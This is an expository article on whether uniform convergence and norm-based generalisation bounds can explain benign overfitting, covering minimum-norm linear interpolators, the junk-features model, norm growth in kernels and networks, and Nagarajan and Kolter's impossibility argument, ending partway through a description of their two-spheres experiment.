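# Uniform convergence and benign overfitting: when generalisation bounds explain interpolating models and when they fail

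## Generalisation bounds, interpolation and benign overfitting

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a predictor learned from a limited set of examples will do on new ones. Most bounds in statistical learning theory come from uniform convergence, a method that bounds the error of every predictor the learning algorithm might have returned, not just the one it returned. The method suits small classes of predictors that fit their data only roughly. It ran into difficulty in the 2010s, when researchers found that neural networks and some much simpler models predict well even after fitting noisy training data exactly. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, and since about 2019 they have disagreed about whether uniform convergence can explain it.

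### Test risk, training error and the choice of a predictor

The training sample consists of n pairs (x, y) of an input and a label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function measures how badly a prediction misses a label; in regression it is usually the squared difference. The test risk L(f) of a predictor f is its expected loss on a fresh pair from the same distribution. The training error L̂(f) is the average loss of f on the n training pairs, and the generalisation gap is L(f) − L̂(f). The Bayes risk is the lowest test risk any predictor can reach.

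Most of the dispute concerns linear regression, where labels follow the rule

y = ⟨w⋆, x⟩ + noise,

with a fixed weight vector w⋆ and independent noise of mean zero and variance σ². Someone who knew w⋆ exactly would still miss by σ² on average, so the Bayes risk is σ². A linear predictor with weights w has test risk σ² plus the expected square of ⟨w − w⋆, x⟩, and this second part is its excess risk. An interpolator is a predictor with zero training error: it reproduces every label in the sample, noise included. An interpolator is consistent if its test risk tends to σ² as n grows.

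The gap between training error and test risk is easy to bound for a predictor fixed in advance. Its losses on the training pairs are n independent draws of a random quantity whose mean is the test risk, so the law of large numbers applies and their average typically lies within about 1/√n of that mean. The argument fails when an algorithm uses the same data to choose the predictor. If a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average about one of them will get all ten right. That person's score is not evidence of knowledge, because we picked them for it. Similarly, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning* that the training error of a predictor chosen for its low training error is a biased estimate of its test risk.

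Uniform convergence answers the difficulty by bounding the largest gap in the whole class F of candidates. A uniform convergence bound has the form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

|L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ ε for all f in F at once.

The inequality covers whichever predictor the algorithm picks. For M predictors with losses between 0 and 1, a standard calculation gives ε = √(log(2M/δ)/(2n)). With a thousand guessers and 10,000 questions instead of ten, ε is about 0.023 at 95% confidence, so none of the guessers is likely to score far above chance. This bound is two-sided because it limits the absolute gap between training error and test risk; a one-sided bound limits only how far test risk exceeds training error.

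This step requires ε to cover the worst member of F, including predictors that the algorithm would never return. Bartlett and colleagues call the step crude, but add that in many situations nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. That constant factor is harmless for most purposes but decisive for interpolators of noisy data.

### Rademacher complexity and norm balls

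Counting predictors is no use when the class is infinite, as it is for linear predictors. The usual substitute is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach to each training input xᵢ a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and find the member of the class whose outputs agree best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that best agreement:

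E sup over f in F of (1/n) |s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ)|.

A class of ±1-valued functions that can match any pattern of signs has Rademacher complexity 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses, and at least half that complexity minus a term of order 1/√n. The expected largest gap therefore goes to zero as n grows exactly when the complexity does.

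The class that matters most here is the norm ball, the set of all linear predictors whose weight vector has Euclidean length at most B. Its complexity takes three lines to bound. For given signs, the agreement of w with the signs is the inner product of w with the vector (s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ)/n, which is largest when w points along that vector, and the maximum is B times the vector's length. The expected length is at most the square root of the expected squared length. In the expected square all cross terms vanish because the signs are independent, which leaves E‖x‖²/n. Hence

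Rademacher complexity of the norm ball ≤ √(B² E‖x‖²/n).

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Even if a model has a million parameters and only a thousand training examples, the bound is small as long as the weight vector has a small norm and the inputs are not too large. Norms therefore seemed a natural way to explain why overparameterised models, those with more parameters than training examples, can generalise.

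Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. An Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but only 9.78% on the test pictures, which is chance. With the true labels and no regularisation (no added device to keep the model simple), the same network fitted the training set perfectly and scored 85.75% on the test set. A class that can fit random labels has Rademacher complexity close to its maximum, so a bound over every function the network can express is trivial. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

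Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, prefer the name "benign interpolation" to "benign overfitting" because they take "overfitting" to imply poor prediction. The experiment left open whether a smaller class, such as a norm ball just large enough to hold the learned weights, could still give a useful bound. That is hard to settle theoretically for deep networks, but in linear regression the learned predictor has an explicit formula, so theorists could calculate both its risk and its norm.

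### The benign overfitting theorem

When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors interpolate the sample. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them. Write X for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and Y for the vector of labels; then

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y.

Gradient descent started from zero converges to this same vector, which is one reason for studying it as a stand-in for trained networks.

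Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when ŵ predicts well. The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs spreads over directions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … its eigenvalues, that is, the variances along its principal directions. After setting aside the k largest, two effective ranks describe the rest:

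r(k) = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …) / μₖ₊₁

R(k) = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …)² / (μₖ₊₁² + μₖ₊₂² + …)

Both ranks measure how many of the remaining directions have comparable variance. If p directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal p. If one direction has variance 1 and 99 others have variance 0.01, then r(0) is 1.99 and R(0) is about 3.9, because the first direction has far more variance than any other. Leaving out that direction gives r(1) = R(1) = 99. In general, R(k) lies between r(k) and r(k)².

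The theorem divides the directions at k⋆, the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a constant times n. Below the cut are a few strong directions, above it a long tail of weak ones. The inputs must be a linear transformation of a vector with independent components whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Up to constants, and for Gaussian noise, the excess risk of ŵ is then with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

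‖w⋆‖² μ₁ max{√(r(0)/n), r(0)/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + σ² log(1/δ) (k⋆/n + n/R(k⋆)).

The expected excess risk is also at least a constant times σ²(k⋆/n + n/R(k⋆)), so the noise part of the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. If k⋆ exceeds a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ².

With the largest variance scaled to 1, overfitting is thus benign when three ratios tend to zero. The ratio r(0)/n compares the total variance of the inputs with the sample size; when it is small, fitting from a finite sample distorts the true signal w⋆ only a little. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) later relaxed this condition in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* so that only the variance in the weak directions counts. The ratio k⋆/n is the usual error in estimating k⋆ coefficients from n noisy examples, and it stays small if there are few strong directions.

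The last ratio, n/R(k⋆), concerns the noise in the n labels, which an interpolator has to store in its weights. If the weak directions far outnumber the examples and have roughly equal variance, the noise spreads thinly over them. New inputs vary little in any one of these directions, and their components there almost never line up with the stored noise, so the noise barely affects predictions.

These conditions are restrictive. For Gaussian data with as many equal-variance directions as examples, the excess risk of ŵ stays above a constant because there are no spare directions across which to spread the noise. For a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, Bartlett and colleagues showed that eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) (log(k+1))^(−β) permit benign overfitting only if α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1. The conditions are much less restrictive if the dimension is finite and grows faster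 than n. Adding a small, equal amount of variance to every direction is then enough, provided the total added is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The theorem does not cover deep networks. Even where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model, its features do not satisfy the assumption of independent components.

The same picture still organises research. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, split the inputs into a small block that carries the signal and a large block N that absorbs the noise. If each input in N has variance s², their condition for the Euclidean norm reads

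s²|N| ≪ n ≪ |N|,

where ≪ means "much smaller than" and |N| is the number of inputs in the block. There must be many more noise-absorbing inputs than examples, yet their combined variance must be small next to the sample size.

### The junk-features model

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, built a model in which all of this can be checked by hand. Each input x = (x_S, x_J) has d_S informative coordinates and d_J junk coordinates, all independent Gaussians. The informative coordinates each have variance 1. The junk coordinates each have variance λ/d_J, so their total variance is always λ. The label depends only on the informative coordinates, so w⋆ = (w⋆_S, 0). The number d_S is fixed, and λ may depend on the sample size n. For each n, d_J goes to infinity first, and then n grows.

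The formula for ŵ contains the n × n matrix XXᵀ, which splits into X_S X_Sᵀ + X_J X_Jᵀ. Consider the junk part. Its diagonal entries are squared lengths of junk vectors, sums of d_J independent squares with mean λ/d_J each, and by the law of large numbers they approach λ. Its off-diagonal entries are inner products of two independent junk vectors. Their mean is zero and their typical size λ/√d_J, so they vanish. In the limit X_J X_Jᵀ is simply λ times the identity matrix, and the informative weights become

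ŵ_S = X_Sᵀ(X_S X_Sᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y.

This is the formula for ridge regression on the informative inputs, which minimises ‖Y − X_S w‖² + λ‖w‖² and so trades fit against the size of the weights. The penalty arises from the junk inputs, although nobody added one explicitly.

The remaining weights ŵ_J contribute nothing to the prediction at a new point in the limit of large d_J, because their contribution depends on the inner products between the new junk vector and the n training junk vectors, all of which vanish as d_J grows. At a training point, one of these is the inner product of a junk vector with itself, which is λ. There the junk weights contribute exactly the residual, the part of the label that ridge regression leaves unfitted. The predictor is therefore ridge regression everywhere except at the training points, where it equals the noisy label.

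The same result follows from calculating the norm needed to fit the residuals. To absorb a residual vector e, the junk weights need squared norm ‖e‖²/λ. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore minimises ‖w_S‖² + ‖Y − X_S w_S‖²/λ, which is the ridge objective divided by λ. This is also why the junk variance must scale as 1/d_J. If it fell more slowly as d_J grew, the norm needed to absorb residuals would shrink to zero, and the junk weights would absorb the signal too. If it fell faster, the interpolator's norm would grow without bound.

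Consistency now follows from ordinary ridge regression. For large n the matrix X_Sᵀ X_S is close to n times the identity, so ridge shrinks the true weights by the factor n/(n + λ) and adds a little noise. Its excess risk is approximately

(λ/(n + λ))² ‖w⋆_S‖² + σ² d_S n/(n + λ)².

The second term always vanishes as n grows, because d_S is fixed. If w⋆_S is nonzero, the first term vanishes exactly when λ grows more slowly than n. With n = 10,000, λ = 100, ten informative inputs, σ² = 1 and ‖w⋆‖ = 1, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second about 0.001. The interpolator fits all 10,000 noisy labels exactly and has a test risk of about 1.001, compared with the best possible risk of 1.

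The effective ranks are consistent with this calculation. The cut-off k⋆ equals d_S. The tail rank R(k⋆) equals d_J, and d_J/n tends to infinity. The rank r(0) equals d_S + λ, which is small compared with n under the same condition on λ.

### Why a constant factor matters

In classical learning problems, the gap between test risk and training error shrinks to zero. A bound a hundred times larger than the gap also shrinks to zero, so theorists have seldom had reason to care about constants. Constants matter when a predictor interpolates noisy data. Its training error is zero, so the gap equals the test risk, which cannot be lower than the noise variance σ². For a consistent interpolator the gap tends to σ², so a bound can prove consistency only if it also tends to σ².

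In the numerical example, a bound that is loose by a factor of 2 would guarantee only that the test risk is at most about 2. A predictor that always outputs zero has the same test risk, σ² + ‖w⋆‖² = 2. The bound would therefore not show that the interpolator had learned anything, even though the interpolator is nearly perfect, and no amount of further data would fix this.

Bartlett and colleagues did not have to meet this requirement because they bounded the excess risk directly, using the formula for ŵ. The excess risk tends to zero, so the unspecified constants in their theorem do not affect the conclusion. Such constants would matter in a bound on the generalisation gap, which does not tend to zero.

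Some bounds cannot show that an interpolator's risk is below twice the noise level, σ². Suppose we keep the training inputs but draw fresh labels for them. The interpolator still predicts the old labels, so its error on each input is the difference of two independent noise terms, whose expected square is 2σ². Many classical bounds use no information about the distribution of the inputs, so they also hold in this case. In their survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett and colleagues concluded that such bounds on excess risk can never fall below the noise level, however large the sample. In the junk-features model, the interpolator does well only because a fresh input has fresh junk features, and a bound that ignores the input distribution cannot account for this.

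The norm-ball bound does use the size of the inputs, and in the junk-features model it comes remarkably close. Nearly all the length of ŵ lies in the junk weights, which must store residuals of total square about σ²n, so ‖ŵ‖² is about σ²n/λ. The expected squared length of an input is d_S + λ. If λ grows, but more slowly than n, then

‖ŵ‖² E‖x‖²/n → σ²,

which is the exact value required. But this product is only the square of the bound on the Rademacher complexity, and the standard passage from complexity to squared loss costs a further factor. That factor involves the steepness of the loss, which depends on the largest label and the largest prediction. Zhou and colleagues calculated that upper limits on these two would have to sum to σ/4 in the limit for the final bound to reach σ². Instead both grow without limit as the sample does, because more examples mean more chances of an extreme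 value.

A proof of consistency along these lines must therefore bound test risk by B² E‖x‖²/n itself, "without even a constant multiplicative factor", as Koehler and colleagues put it. Standard uniform convergence proofs introduce such factors at several steps, which added to doubts that uniform convergence could explain benign overfitting at all. For Gaussian inputs, however, Koehler and colleagues proved a bound with leading constant 1 by restricting uniform convergence to interpolators.

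## Norm-based bounds that grow as training data are added

The norm-ball bound falls as 1/√n only if the norm B stays constant as the sample grows. The norm of an interpolator of noisy labels grows because the weights must fit a new noise term for each added example, and the earlier examples do not help to predict it. In the junk-features model, for example, ‖ŵ‖² is about σ²n/λ, so for fixed λ the growth of B cancels the √n in the denominator and the bound on the Rademacher complexity stops falling. More generally, a bound proportional to B^α/n^β falls only if B grows more slowly than n^(β/α).

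### Kernel classifiers on noisy labels

The norm of a kernel machine can grow much faster than √n, as Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) showed in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. A kernel machine is a linear predictor on a fixed and possibly infinite list of features of the input. The kernel K(x, z) is the inner product of the features of two inputs x and z. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2s²)), with a chosen width s. The machine's norm is the length of its weight vector in feature space.

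Their theorem concerns labels of +1 or −1 that the d-dimensional input does not fully determine. With high probability, every Gaussian-kernel classifier that fits all the training labels by at least a margin t has a norm greater than

a · exp(b · n^(1/d)),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on t. Without the margin condition the result would be empty, because anyone can shrink a classifier's norm by scaling down its outputs.

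The proof itself uses uniform convergence. The fat-shattering dimension of a ball of radius R in the feature space is the largest number of points that functions in the ball can label in every possible way with a margin γ. It grows only like (log(R/γ))^d. For every function in the ball, the gap between test risk and training error is at most about C₁γ + C₂√(dimension/n). With noisy labels, the expected margin loss of any function is at least some positive constant. A classifier that clears the margin on every training point has zero training loss, so its gap is at least that constant. This requires a dimension proportional to n, and therefore a radius exponential in n^(1/d). Any ball large enough to contain such a classifier is thus too large for its uniform convergence bound to be informative.

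Most bounds for kernel methods have the form C₁ + C₂ · norm^α/n^β, so they diverge for these classifiers. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues point out that they contain a non-zero accuracy parameter and so do not apply to exact interpolators.

In high dimensions, the exponential in the theorem grows slowly with n. With d = 50 and b = 1, raising n from 10,000 to a million raises exp(n^(1/d)) only from about 3.3 to 3.7. The experiments are therefore better evidence about realistic sample sizes. In one of them, the data had 50 input coordinates and two almost perfectly separable classes. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, yet test error stayed at the Bayes level. The norm also rose quickly with n. When the classes already overlapped so much that even the best classifier erred 15.9% of the time, adding label noise hardly changed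 the norm.

The same contrast appeared in real data. Adding 1% label noise sharply raised the norm on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with few ambiguous labels, while adding 10% made little difference on TIMIT, a speech dataset that was already noisy. On both datasets, test error rose only about as much as the best possible classifier's would. With 80% of the labels corrupted, interpolators still performed much better than chance on MNIST and on the overlapping synthetic classes. A useful bound in that setting would have to lie in the narrow range between the Bayes risk and the error of random guessing.

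### Measurements on trained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1024 on MNIST without adding label noise. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, so the weights changed after every example. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training data with a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Fixing the margin let them compare networks trained on different amounts of data.

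Test error fell as n^(−0.43). The Euclidean distance of the weights from their random initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The product of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the most that a weight matrix can stretch a vector, grew about in proportion to n. Both quantities matter because many published bounds for deep networks have roughly the form

(constant/(margin · √n)) × (product of spectral norms) × (relative distance from initialisation).

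The product alone contributes a factor of n, which grows faster than the √n in the denominator. The two bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter computed grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, a hundredfold increase in data divides the test error by about 7 and multiplies the bounds by about 23.

Any ball that holds all the solutions the algorithm might reach must grow with n, even if it is not centred on the initial weights. Two networks that started from the same weights and were trained on independent samples ended up farther apart as n grew. The same happened when both networks were trained on the same sample in different orders.

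The rate of growth depended heavily on the set-up:

| Set-up | Scaling of the bounds |
|---|---|
| Width 1024, batch size 1, margin 10 | at least n^0.68 |
| Width 128 | at least n^0.94 |
| Width 2000 | at least n^0.79 |
| Median training margin in place of 10 | at least n^0.48 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | almost flat, at best n^(−0.066) |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) |

With larger batches, the bounds did fall as the sample size n grew, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error, which scaled as n^(−0.44). At a fixed sample size of 16,384, using smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while test error improved slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weight updates, which lengthens the path the weights take without harming predictions.

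This source of growth differs from the label noise in the kernel experiments, so noisy labels are sufficient but not necessary for norms to grow. Belkin and colleagues had already noted that norms for smooth kernels diverge even with noiseless class labels, because the true classifier jumps at the class boundary and no smooth function of finite norm matches it.

### Large bounds and growing bounds

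A bound can be too large to be useful and still shrink as data are added. The classical parameter-counting bound is of order depth × width/√n for networks of this kind. Ignoring constants, it is about 21 for the MNIST network with all 60,000 training images, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1, but it would fall below 1 at about 26 million images. The norm-based bounds were meant to improve on it by replacing the parameter count with a smaller quantity, though that quantity itself depends on n.

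*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, and in many cases impossible to compute. Lei and Xie (2026) made progress on the size of these bounds in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, which bounds two-layer networks by a path norm measured from initialisation. This norm is the sum, over hidden units, of the distance the unit's input weights have moved times the size of its output weight. In experiments on distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images and a batch size of 256, the bound stayed below 1 even for heavily overparameterised networks. But Lei and Xie varied the width and not n, added no label noise, and stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 passes. Their experiments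 therefore show that the bound can be small, but not how it changes with n or how it behaves for networks that interpolate noisy data.

Recent measurements suggest that the MNIST result may not hold generally. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. They tracked another version of the path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every route from input to output. They divided this sum by n and took the square root. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the resulting measure fell steadily as n grew, and faster than the test error. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, the measure started about a million times smaller and did not fall steadily. With a tenfold lower learning rate, Adam gave a large measure again, which fell by four orders of magnitude as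 n grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three set-ups.

Other norms were just as sensitive. On a second network, DenseNet-121, the distance from initialisation (also scaled by 1/√n) fell and then rose under Adam but declined steadily under gradient descent with momentum. The curve for a measure based on the parameter count kept the same shape throughout. So a norm-based bound need not grow with n, but its trend can depend on training choices that hardly affect the test error. A falling bound is therefore weak evidence that the norm explains generalisation.

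Linear regression offers a possible reason. In *Closed-form ℓᵣ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025), Zhang and Louis studied the interpolator with the smallest ℓₚ norm, (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), for p between 1 and 2, and measured its weights in another norm, ℓᵣ, with r between 1 and p. Once the sample size n is large enough for the true signal to dominate, the ℓᵣ norm levels off if r is above 2(p − 1) and keeps growing as n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))) if r is below it. For p = 1.9 the threshold is 1.8, so the ℓ₁ norm grows as about n^0.44 while the ℓ₁.₉ norm of the same predictor levels off. Changing a network's optimiser could similarly change how a fixed norm grows with n, if it changes which interpolator the network reaches.

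These laws assume equal-variance Gaussian input features whose number grows in proportion to n. Zhou and colleagues note that no interpolator is consistent in this case, so the laws describe how norms behave but not benign overfitting.

In some settings, the norm provably stays small as training data are added. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used Rademacher complexity to prove a bound of order L⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithms, for very wide networks of depth L. They assumed that the network's features at initialisation separate the two classes with a margin γ. Gradient descent can then fit the data without moving far from its starting point, however many examples there are. Noisy labels break this assumption because, as n grows, nearly identical inputs eventually have opposite labels, which rules out any fixed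 margin.

### A norm ball in which the worst gap diverges

Zhou and colleagues studied the smallest norm ball that contains the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ in the junk-features model. They proved that the largest absolute gap between training and population error in this ball tends to infinity whenever λ grows more slowly than n. Any two-sided bound for the ball must therefore also tend to infinity, which experiments on particular bounds cannot show. When there is a signal to learn, this condition on λ is the same one that makes ŵ consistent.

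The proof starts from an exact formula for the gap. Let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n be the covariance matrix of the sample, ξ the vector of the n noise terms, and v = w − w⋆ the error of a weight vector. Subtracting the training error from the test risk gives

L(w) − L̂(w) = (σ² − ‖ξ‖²/n) + vᵀ(Σ − Σ̂)v + 2⟨v, Xᵀξ⟩/n.

The first bracket vanishes as n grows. To make the middle term large, point v along the direction in which the sample covariance is most wrong, and choose its sign so that the last term does not work against it. A vector v of length ‖ŵ‖ − ‖w⋆‖ keeps w inside the ball. The worst gap is therefore at least

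‖Σ − Σ̂‖ · (‖ŵ‖ − ‖w⋆‖)²,

minus a vanishing term, where ‖Σ − Σ̂‖ is the spectral norm of the covariance error.

For Gaussian data this error is at least a constant times √((d_S + λ)/n), or about √(λ/n) when λ is large. It tends to zero, as one would hope, but the squared norm that multiplies it is about σ²n/λ. The product is of order

√(λ/n) · σ²n/λ = σ²√(n/λ).

Suppose λ = √n and σ² = 1. Up to constants, the worst gap is then about 10 at n = 10,000 and 32 at n = 1,000,000, while the test risk of ŵ tends to 1. Adding data therefore improves the predictor but loosens even the best two-sided bound for its norm ball. Centring the ball on w⋆ instead of zero does not help, because ‖w⋆‖ is negligible next to ‖ŵ‖.

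The Rademacher complexity of this ball stays near σ, so the divergence comes from the squared loss. Some predictors in the ball have outputs of typical size σ√(n/λ), and multiplying this by the complexity σ gives the same order, σ²√(n/λ). A more careful proof therefore could not simply drop the factor for the steepness of the loss.

The large covariance error comes from chance correlations between informative and junk inputs. Each correlation is tiny, but there are so many junk inputs that some combination of them correlates noticeably with an informative input in the sample. The worst predictor puts about half its squared length on the informative input and half on that combination. At n = 10,000 and λ = 100, this predictor has a test risk of roughly 50 and a training error of roughly 40. Reversing the sign of one of these two parts makes the training error exceed the test risk. Zhou and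 colleagues proved divergence only for the absolute gap but expected the one-sided gap to diverge as well, and this calculation supports that expectation.

Both of these predictors are far from fitting the data, so no interpolation algorithm would return them. The theorem therefore does not rule out bounds over smaller classes, such as the interpolators in the ball or the predictors the algorithm returns on typical samples.

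## The argument that no two-sided uniform bound can explain good interpolators

Some predictors in a norm ball make the worst gap over the ball diverge. One way to exclude them is to shrink the class to only the predictors the algorithm returns, but two sceptical arguments in 2019 suggested that even this would not be enough. Mikhail Belkin, a co-author of the kernel experiments, doubted that sufficiently tight bounds existed. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which every two-sided uniform bound fails, however small the class.

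### Belkin's doubts about the constants

In a July 2019 talk at the Simons Institute, quoted by Zhou and colleagues, Belkin said that there are no uniform bounds with constants tight enough to explain interpolation "and no reason they should exist". Belkin's lecture slides at the Institute for Advanced Study illustrate the difficulty with a problem in which a bound must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. These figures fit a ten-class task with 80% of the labels replaced at random, where the best possible classifier errs about 72% of the time and guessing errs 90%.

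Belkin objected that the constant in the bound would therefore have to be exact, and no known bound had an exact constant. He also found it unclear how a measure of capacity could reflect the Bayes risk, which is a property of the data and not of the class. He concluded that a new theory of induction could not be based on uniform laws of large numbers with capacity control.

The junk-features model gives at least a partial answer to the question about the Bayes risk. In that model, the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is about σ²n/λ, so a capacity measure based on that norm depends on the noise. The point about constants applied to the bounds known in 2019 and did not rule out better ones.

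### The tightest bound for a given algorithm

Nagarajan and Kolter proved an impossibility result. They defined the smallest class that a uniform bound could use for a given algorithm and data distribution, so that they could rule out every such bound, including those not yet devised.

Fix a small failure probability δ, and choose a collection T of typical datasets with total probability at least 1 − δ. Run the algorithm on every dataset in T, and let H be the set of predictors it returns. Writing L̂_S(f) for the average loss of f on a dataset S, the tightest algorithm-dependent bound is

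ε_alg = smallest value, over all choices of T, of the largest |L(f) − L̂_S(f)| for f in H and S in T.

H is the smallest class that covers the algorithm, because removing any predictor would leave out the algorithm's output on some typical dataset. A two-sided uniform bound for any larger class that contains H, such as a norm ball, is therefore at least ε_alg.

This definition takes the largest value over f and S separately, so it includes each predictor's error on typical datasets other than the one that produced it. On most of these datasets the error is close to the test risk, because they are in effect fresh test sets. But ε_alg is large if each predictor does badly on even one typical dataset.

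### A linear classifier and its mirrored training set

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier for labels y that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has K signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with ‖u‖² = 1/n. The noise part z has independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The signal determines the label, so there is no label noise.

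The weights start at zero. For each training example the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 to raise y⟨w, x⟩, which adds yx to the weights. In the signal coordinates every example adds the same vector 2u, so the total is 2nu. In the noise coordinates the weights become y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ, a sum of unrelated noise vectors.

The classifier is right about an input when the score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. Three terms make up this score:

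- The signal contributes ⟨2nu, 2u⟩ = 4n‖u‖² = 4.
- If the input is a training example, its own noise vector is part of the weights and contributes its squared length, about 32.
- The noise vectors of the other examples contribute a sum of about n random inner products. Each has standard deviation 32/√D, so the sum has standard deviation 32√(n/D).

With D = 1000n, the last standard deviation is almost exactly 1, and the scores are as follows.

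| Input | Signal | Own noise | Other examples' noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | +4 | +32 | ±1 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | +4 | none | ±1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | +4 | −32 | ±1 | about −28 |

The classifier fits every training example by a wide margin. It misclassifies a new example only when the random term falls about four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set S, while keeping the signals and labels the same, gives a mirrored dataset S′. The classifier misclassifies every example in S′, because a random term of size 1 cannot make up a deficit of 28.

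A standard norm-based bound fails here. The squared length of the weights is about 4n + 32n, so ‖w‖ is about 6√n. The Rademacher complexity of the corresponding norm ball is at most about 6√32, or 34. Dividing by the training margin of 36 gives 0.94 before any further constants, and this does not fall as n grows. By the theorem, a class smaller than the ball cannot give a useful bound either, even if it fixes the signal weights at their learned value and keeps only typical noise weights. For δ below 1/4 and large enough D, ε_alg is at least 1 − ε, although the algorithm's generalisation gap is at most ε.

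The choice D = 1000n only illustrates the arithmetic. The proof requires D to be at least about 1152·n·ln(6n/δ), which is roughly 15,000n when n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1. Oddly, the example's test error rises with n for fixed D, because more training examples put more noise into the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact of the algorithm recovering the signal perfectly. If the algorithm had to estimate the signal, there would be an extra error of order √(K/n). With enough noise coordinates, this error would dominate and the total would fall as n grows.

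### Why the mirrored datasets stay in the collection

A uniform bound may ignore datasets with total probability δ. This makes it easy to exclude the mirrored dataset of any single predictor, which is just one among infinitely many, but the bound must hold on the same set of datasets T for every predictor in H.

A Gaussian vector and its negative are equally likely, so S′ has the same probability density as S. Datasets therefore come in pairs, and each member of a pair is typically the bad dataset for the predictor learned from the other. T would have to leave out about half of all datasets by probability to exclude one member of every pair. With δ = 0.05, T can leave out at most 5%, so the pairs that lose a member have a total probability of at most 10%.

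The formal proof applies a union bound to four conditions on a randomly drawn S: S is in T, S′ is in T, the predictor learned from S has test error at most ε, and this predictor misclassifies all of S′. Each condition fails with probability at most δ, so all four hold together with probability at least 1 − 4δ. This is positive when δ is below 1/4, so at least one S satisfies all four. Its predictor has test error at most ε and an error of 1 on S′, a gap of at least 1 − ε.

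The argument works even if every predictor in H has test error at most ε. The gap is large because the error on S′ exceeds the test error, so a one-sided bound would not have to cover it. Bounds that vary by predictor do no better, because almost every predictor has its own mirrored dataset in T.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, showed with a simpler example that this argument does not need high-dimensional noise. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier follows the true rule except on the bitwise complements of its training inputs, which it mislabels. With 1,000 examples and strings of 40 bits, the test error is at most about one in a billion, yet the expected worst gap between training and test error over the possible classifiers exceeds 0.999999. The errors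 have a tiny total probability, but where they fall depends on the whole training set.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved the result for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which training changes only the output weights. One step on an example (x, y) adds y·exp(‖(x + v)/2‖²) to the output at any other input v, so a training example most affects inputs that share its noise. The bad dataset keeps the noise and reverses the signal and the label. At each of its points, the training example with the same noise contributes about exp(D) towards the wrong label, while each example with the right label contributes only about exp(3D/4). The wrong contribution outweighs n right ones once D is a large enough multiple of ln n, so this network needs far fewer noise coordinates than the linear classifier.

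### The two-spheres experiment

These examples have noise coordinates or artificial learning rules. To test whether ordinary training produces the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter ran an experiment on data without separate noise coordinates. The two classes were distributed uniformly on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units using stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 64, until it classified 99% of the training data with a margin of at least 10. The training sets had about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, always more than the input dimension.

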